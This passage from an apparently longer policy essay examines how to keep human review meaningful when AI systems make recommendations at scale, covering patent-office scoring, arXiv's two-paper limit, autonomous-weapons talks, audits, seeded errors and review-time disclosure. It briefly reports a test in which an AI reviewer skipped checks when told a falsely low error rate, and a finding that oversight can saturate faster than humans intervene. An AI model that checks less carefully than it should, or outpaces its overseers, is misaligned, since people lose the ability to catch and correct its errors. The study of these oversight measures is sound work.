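where each x is the application's count divided by the median for past applications in the field, and each w is a weight that the office estimates from its records of review time. With all the weights at 1, an application with twice the usual claims, three times the usual length and half the usual references scores 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. Counting anything below the median as 1 stops applicants from offsetting an enormous text with a short list of references.

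A cap then limits reviewers' total time, for example to 100 hours a week, and any unfinished work waits until the following week. Because the cap applies to hours actually worked, nobody has to hurry even if the score underestimates a submission. A backlog will still grow if more than 100 hours of work arrive each week.

An applicant can still make a submission that scores above a threshold, or that exceeds their allowance, by waiting at an office that checks their identity at the start and end of the wait. The wait might be two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold, so a score of eight times the threshold would mean sixteen hours. Each wait admits one submission, so someone who used a language model to write 100,000 oversized applications would have to wait 100,000 times.

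Naito chose waiting over a fee because a rich company can pay any number of fees, but accepts that such a company can also hire people to wait. If an application is worth 10,000, a stand-in costs 30 an hour and the score is twice the threshold, the base wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter anyone. The route would therefore deter people who submit many nearly worthless applications, but not a company with one valuable invention. It would also be hard on disabled people and those who live far from an office. Naito does not recommend the route as it stands, but offers it as proof that a route can meet all the scheme's requirements at once.

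Naito ran a model 100,000 times with different assumptions about growth, hiring and evasion, and compared the scheme with only adding review capacity. In the median run, the work first exceeded capacity after eight years with the scheme and after five without it.

Nobody has tried the scheme, so these figures follow from the assumed ranges. The score is the weakest part. If applicants learn to get around it within about six years, the scheme outlasts added capacity in fewer than half of the runs. Naito concedes that they might learn to do so in one or two years, since language models are good at rewriting a text to fit a length limit. A plain limit on the number of submissions does better. It outlasts added capacity alone in about 80 percent of the runs where submissions grow by 50 to 100 percent a year and running the limit takes nothing away from reviewing.

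Even with the full scheme, someone would still have to decide which submissions wait, because half of the demand would exceed capacity by the tenth year in the median run. Without the scheme, the share would be 82 percent.

Most of these measures are unnecessary for an insurer or an army, which can set its own system to make fewer recommendations. The cap on review hours would still apply, as would Naito's ban on clearing several submissions with one action. If that ban had covered approvals of recommendations, it would have prevented a doctor from signing fifty denials at once.

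### arXiv's two papers a month

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, introduced a submission limit on October 1, 2026. Each person may now submit two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained that volunteer moderators used to restrict only the few people who submitted far more than anyone could plausibly write, and that AI had made it unclear how much that is. Submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and generated almost 9,000 support tickets that month. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

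The limit may do little to reduce the total, because it applies to each person, not to the site as a whole. At two papers each, a little over 20,000 people could have submitted all of September's papers, and most researchers probably never posted more than two a month. A paper also counts only toward the limit of the person who submits it, not its other authors. The science blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns submitting.

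Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has made the pace of science depend on how much time its volunteers have, when researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers count towards the limit of two, and nobody may have more than three active submissions at once, so a productive researcher could wait months to post finished work. Naito answers such complaints by arguing that a right to submit is not a right to immediate processing, and that overloaded reviewers would otherwise give everyone a worse review. This is convincing for a patent office, where a bad patent can harm other companies for years, but less so for arXiv, which does not certify that its papers are correct. Publishing more of them with lighter checks might do little damage.

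A limit on the number of submissions can also make each one longer. The European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, and according to Naito, applicants then filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. The US patent office tried a stricter rule in 2007 that limited each application to 25 claims as of right. Opponents challenged it in court, and the office withdrew it in 2009.

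### Limits on autonomous weapons

Countries in the UN talks on autonomous weapons are discussing limits on how much a weapon may do after a person activates it. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. For others, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes restrictions on the types of targets and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

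The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), has similar wording. Under the draft, states should make sure that the people responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting its types of targets, the duration and area of its operation, and the number of engagements it can carry out autonomously. The draft gives no figures, and "should" is weaker than the wording of its outright prohibitions.

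A limit on engagements in effect limits the size of a batch approval. If a commander can authorise a drone to attack at most five vehicles within an hour in one valley, each decision covers at most five attacks, in a place whose current state the commander can check. However, this does not limit how many drones the commander may authorise in that hour, so a limit on approvals would also be needed.

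The draft would probably not cover Lavender or Maven, because a person approves the target in both systems. It describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator", but doesn't specify how much intervention is enough. If one click counts as intervention, an army could avoid the restrictions by adding a person who approves every target within a second.

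The countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference, but failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, but the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years to draft an agreement and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding, so binding limits are unlikely before 2029. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

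### Objections to a limit

With any minimum review time, a reviewer can let the timer run while looking at a phone. This is why the court orders against debt-collection law firms listed documents to open instead of setting a minimum time. But a timer does give a doctor less reason to skip the file, because skipping it doesn't let them finish sooner.

How carefully the doctor then reads the file may depend on how often they think the AI is wrong. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked drafts written by another AI against company filings. When the reviewer was told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of the drafts, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The test used a single AI model and no people, but if people respond similarly, telling them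 the true error rate might do more good than a timer.

Organisations can also bundle cases, so that one approval covers a whole family's claims or every building in a compound. So a limit has to count outcomes, such as patients refused, posts removed or places struck, rather than approvals. It could make an exception for exact duplicates, such as copies of the same spam message. Somebody will exploit the exception, and regulators will have to keep refining it, as the Food and Drug Administration did when it decided that some smears count as half a slide.

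The most serious objection to limiting review rates is that delay does harm. While a case waits for review, a patient may go without treatment, a threat may stay online or a rocket crew may fire. The harm depends largely on what happens to a case in the meantime. If an insurer has to pay any claim that it hasn't properly reviewed by the deadline, the insurer bears the cost of the backlog instead of the patient. The limit can also apply to refusals alone, so that approvals go out as fast as the software can make them. Some unnecessary treatment would get through, but the insurer could hire more doctors to review claims.

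Content moderation has no equally safe default, because leaving a post up and taking it down can both do harm. A platform could show a flagged post to fewer people until a moderator reviews it, as some already do. An army could exempt urgent targets from the limit and review them afterwards, but under pressure it will be tempted to call every target urgent. It would have to record how many of its targets it exempted, and someone outside the chain of command would have to check the records.

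Another objection to limits on review rates is that rivals may not slow down too. This objection is weak among insurers in one state, since the same limit would bind all of them, but much stronger in war, as the outcome in Geneva suggests. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that Western armies can't keep their present form of oversight and also select targets at machine speed, but argues that they should redesign oversight instead of giving it up, because good oversight is a strategic advantage. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it is wise, since a lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a local population against the forces it had been helping.

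This seems right for strikes on fixed sites, where hitting the wrong building can do more harm than waiting an hour. It is less persuasive for air defence, where a delay of a few seconds can let a missile through. Summers notes that armies already let air defence machines fire without approval, within narrow conditions that people set in advance.

A civilian version of the problem arises when a company's AI agents deal with other companies' agents. The company can slow down its own agents but not the outside agents that send them requests. Reid and colleagues list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one way such systems can fail, and they find that a company can no longer control the whole system alone once other organisations' agents take part.

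Cases differ in difficulty, which is a good objection to a minimum time per decision but a weaker one to an output cap. With a cap, a moderator can clear ninety duplicates in a few minutes and spend the rest of the hour on one threat. But a cap based on averages also lets a company rush hard cases by adding easy ones. An insurer whose doctors approve thousands of obvious payments could rush the refusals and stay under the cap. Separate caps for each type of case would prevent this but would require more rules for deciding which type a case belongs to.

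Finally, a limit might lead firms to drop human review. TikTok already removes about 94 percent of violating content in the EU without it, and the law allows this. If each human decision had to take at least a minute, automation would become more attractive. A limit can therefore only work where another law requires a person to decide, as many US states do for medical denials. Even there, a company may prefer to lobby against that requirement. For content removal, where no such requirement exists, regulating the error rate of the whole system would make more sense, whether people or software make the decisions.

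### Random audits

An audit measures the error rate among approved recommendations, which a limit on review time is meant to influence indirectly. If 140 randomly chosen cases contain no errors, the 3/n rule described earlier gives 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 2.1 percent. Checking 140 cases at four minutes each would take a little over nine hours.

The calculation assumes that auditors catch every error. If they catch only 60 percent, the same 140 clean cases show only that the error rate is below 3.5 percent. Auditors also have to start again with each new version of the AI.

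Audits work better than a limit on review rates when cases are similar and mistakes are reversible. A platform that removes a million spam comments a day learns far more from a few hundred careful checks than from making someone look at each comment for a minute. A limit works better when each person is entitled to an individual decision, because an audit of 140 refusals doesn't help a patient who wasn't in the sample.

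### Seeded errors

Airport security software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. An insurer could similarly insert deliberately wrong denial recommendations into its reviewers' queues. This would expose reviewers who let a timer run without checking the case, which records of review times cannot do.

Seeded errors may also make reviewers better at finding real ones, since people miss more errors when errors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the organisation adds 50 false ones, the share of wrong cases rises from 1 percent to almost 6 percent, and review time increases by about 5 percent. But the seeded errors have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, because reviewers who learn to recognise obvious fakes can score well on the test and still miss the real mistakes.

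A rule that reviewers must catch at least 80 percent of seeded errors seems better than a rule that they must spend at least four minutes on each recommendation, because it lets the organisation find the quickest way to review properly. A regulator would have to supply or approve the seeded errors, since an organisation that writes its own test has an incentive to make it easy.

### Sorting by risk and helping the reviewer

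An organisation can also give more time to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and 35 of those errors are among the 200 recommendations with the highest risk scores. A team with about 17 hours can spend one minute on each of the 1,000 recommendations or five minutes on each of those 200.

The better choice depends on how hard the errors are to find. If κ, the average time to find an error, is one minute, checking everything catches about 32 errors and checking only the risky cases catches 35, only slightly more. If κ is five minutes, checking everything catches 9 and checking the risky cases catches 22. Sorting cases by risk therefore helps most with long files, where a uniform minimum of one minute would achieve little. The drawback is that nobody checks the other 800 cases, so the 15 errors in them will go unfound unless someone audits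 a sample.

AI tools that help reviewers check cases lower κ, as the highlighted passages did for the law students who checked default judgments. In Lijo's model, a lower κ reduces both the errors that get through and the total cost, while a more accurate AI mostly just saves the reviewer time until it is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. A fixed minimum review time would weaken the incentive to buy tools that speed up checking. If the law requires four minutes per case, a company gains no extra output from software that lets a doctor find the right page in ten seconds.

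Neither approach helps much if the organisation doesn't want its reviewers to find mistakes. An insurer that profits from wrong refusals could sort cases by the risk of an expensive appeal instead of the risk of harm to the patient, and buy tools that find reasons to refuse. An output cap, by contrast, constrains insurers whether or not they want mistakes found.

### Publishing review times and override rates

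The public knows about Cigna's review time of 1.2 seconds because ProPublica obtained internal documents, and about Gulko's of four seconds because someone sued his firm. A law could instead require organisations to publish how long their reviewers take and how many recommendations they reject, figures that many organisations already record.

Publishing review times has an advantage over setting a limit while nobody knows what the right limit would be. Regulators could compare insurers that handle similar claims, and would notice if one insurer's doctors took four minutes per case and another's took two seconds. The figures would have to show the spread of review times for each type of case, not only the average.

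Override rates are easy to manipulate. An insurer that wants to look careful can tell its doctors to overturn 5 percent of recommendations, and they may pick the ones that cost the insurer least to overturn. Publishing the share of seeded errors caught alongside the override rate would make manipulation harder, because random overrides would not raise that share by much.

Publishing review times works best when someone can act on them. An employer can move its health plan to another insurer, and a regulator can open an investigation. A patient who depends on that employer's plan usually can't switch, and people in a war zone couldn't act on a targeting team's average review time even if the army published it. An army could still report its review times in confidence to a parliamentary committee or an inspector general, who could then ask why the team spent only 20 seconds reviewing a target.
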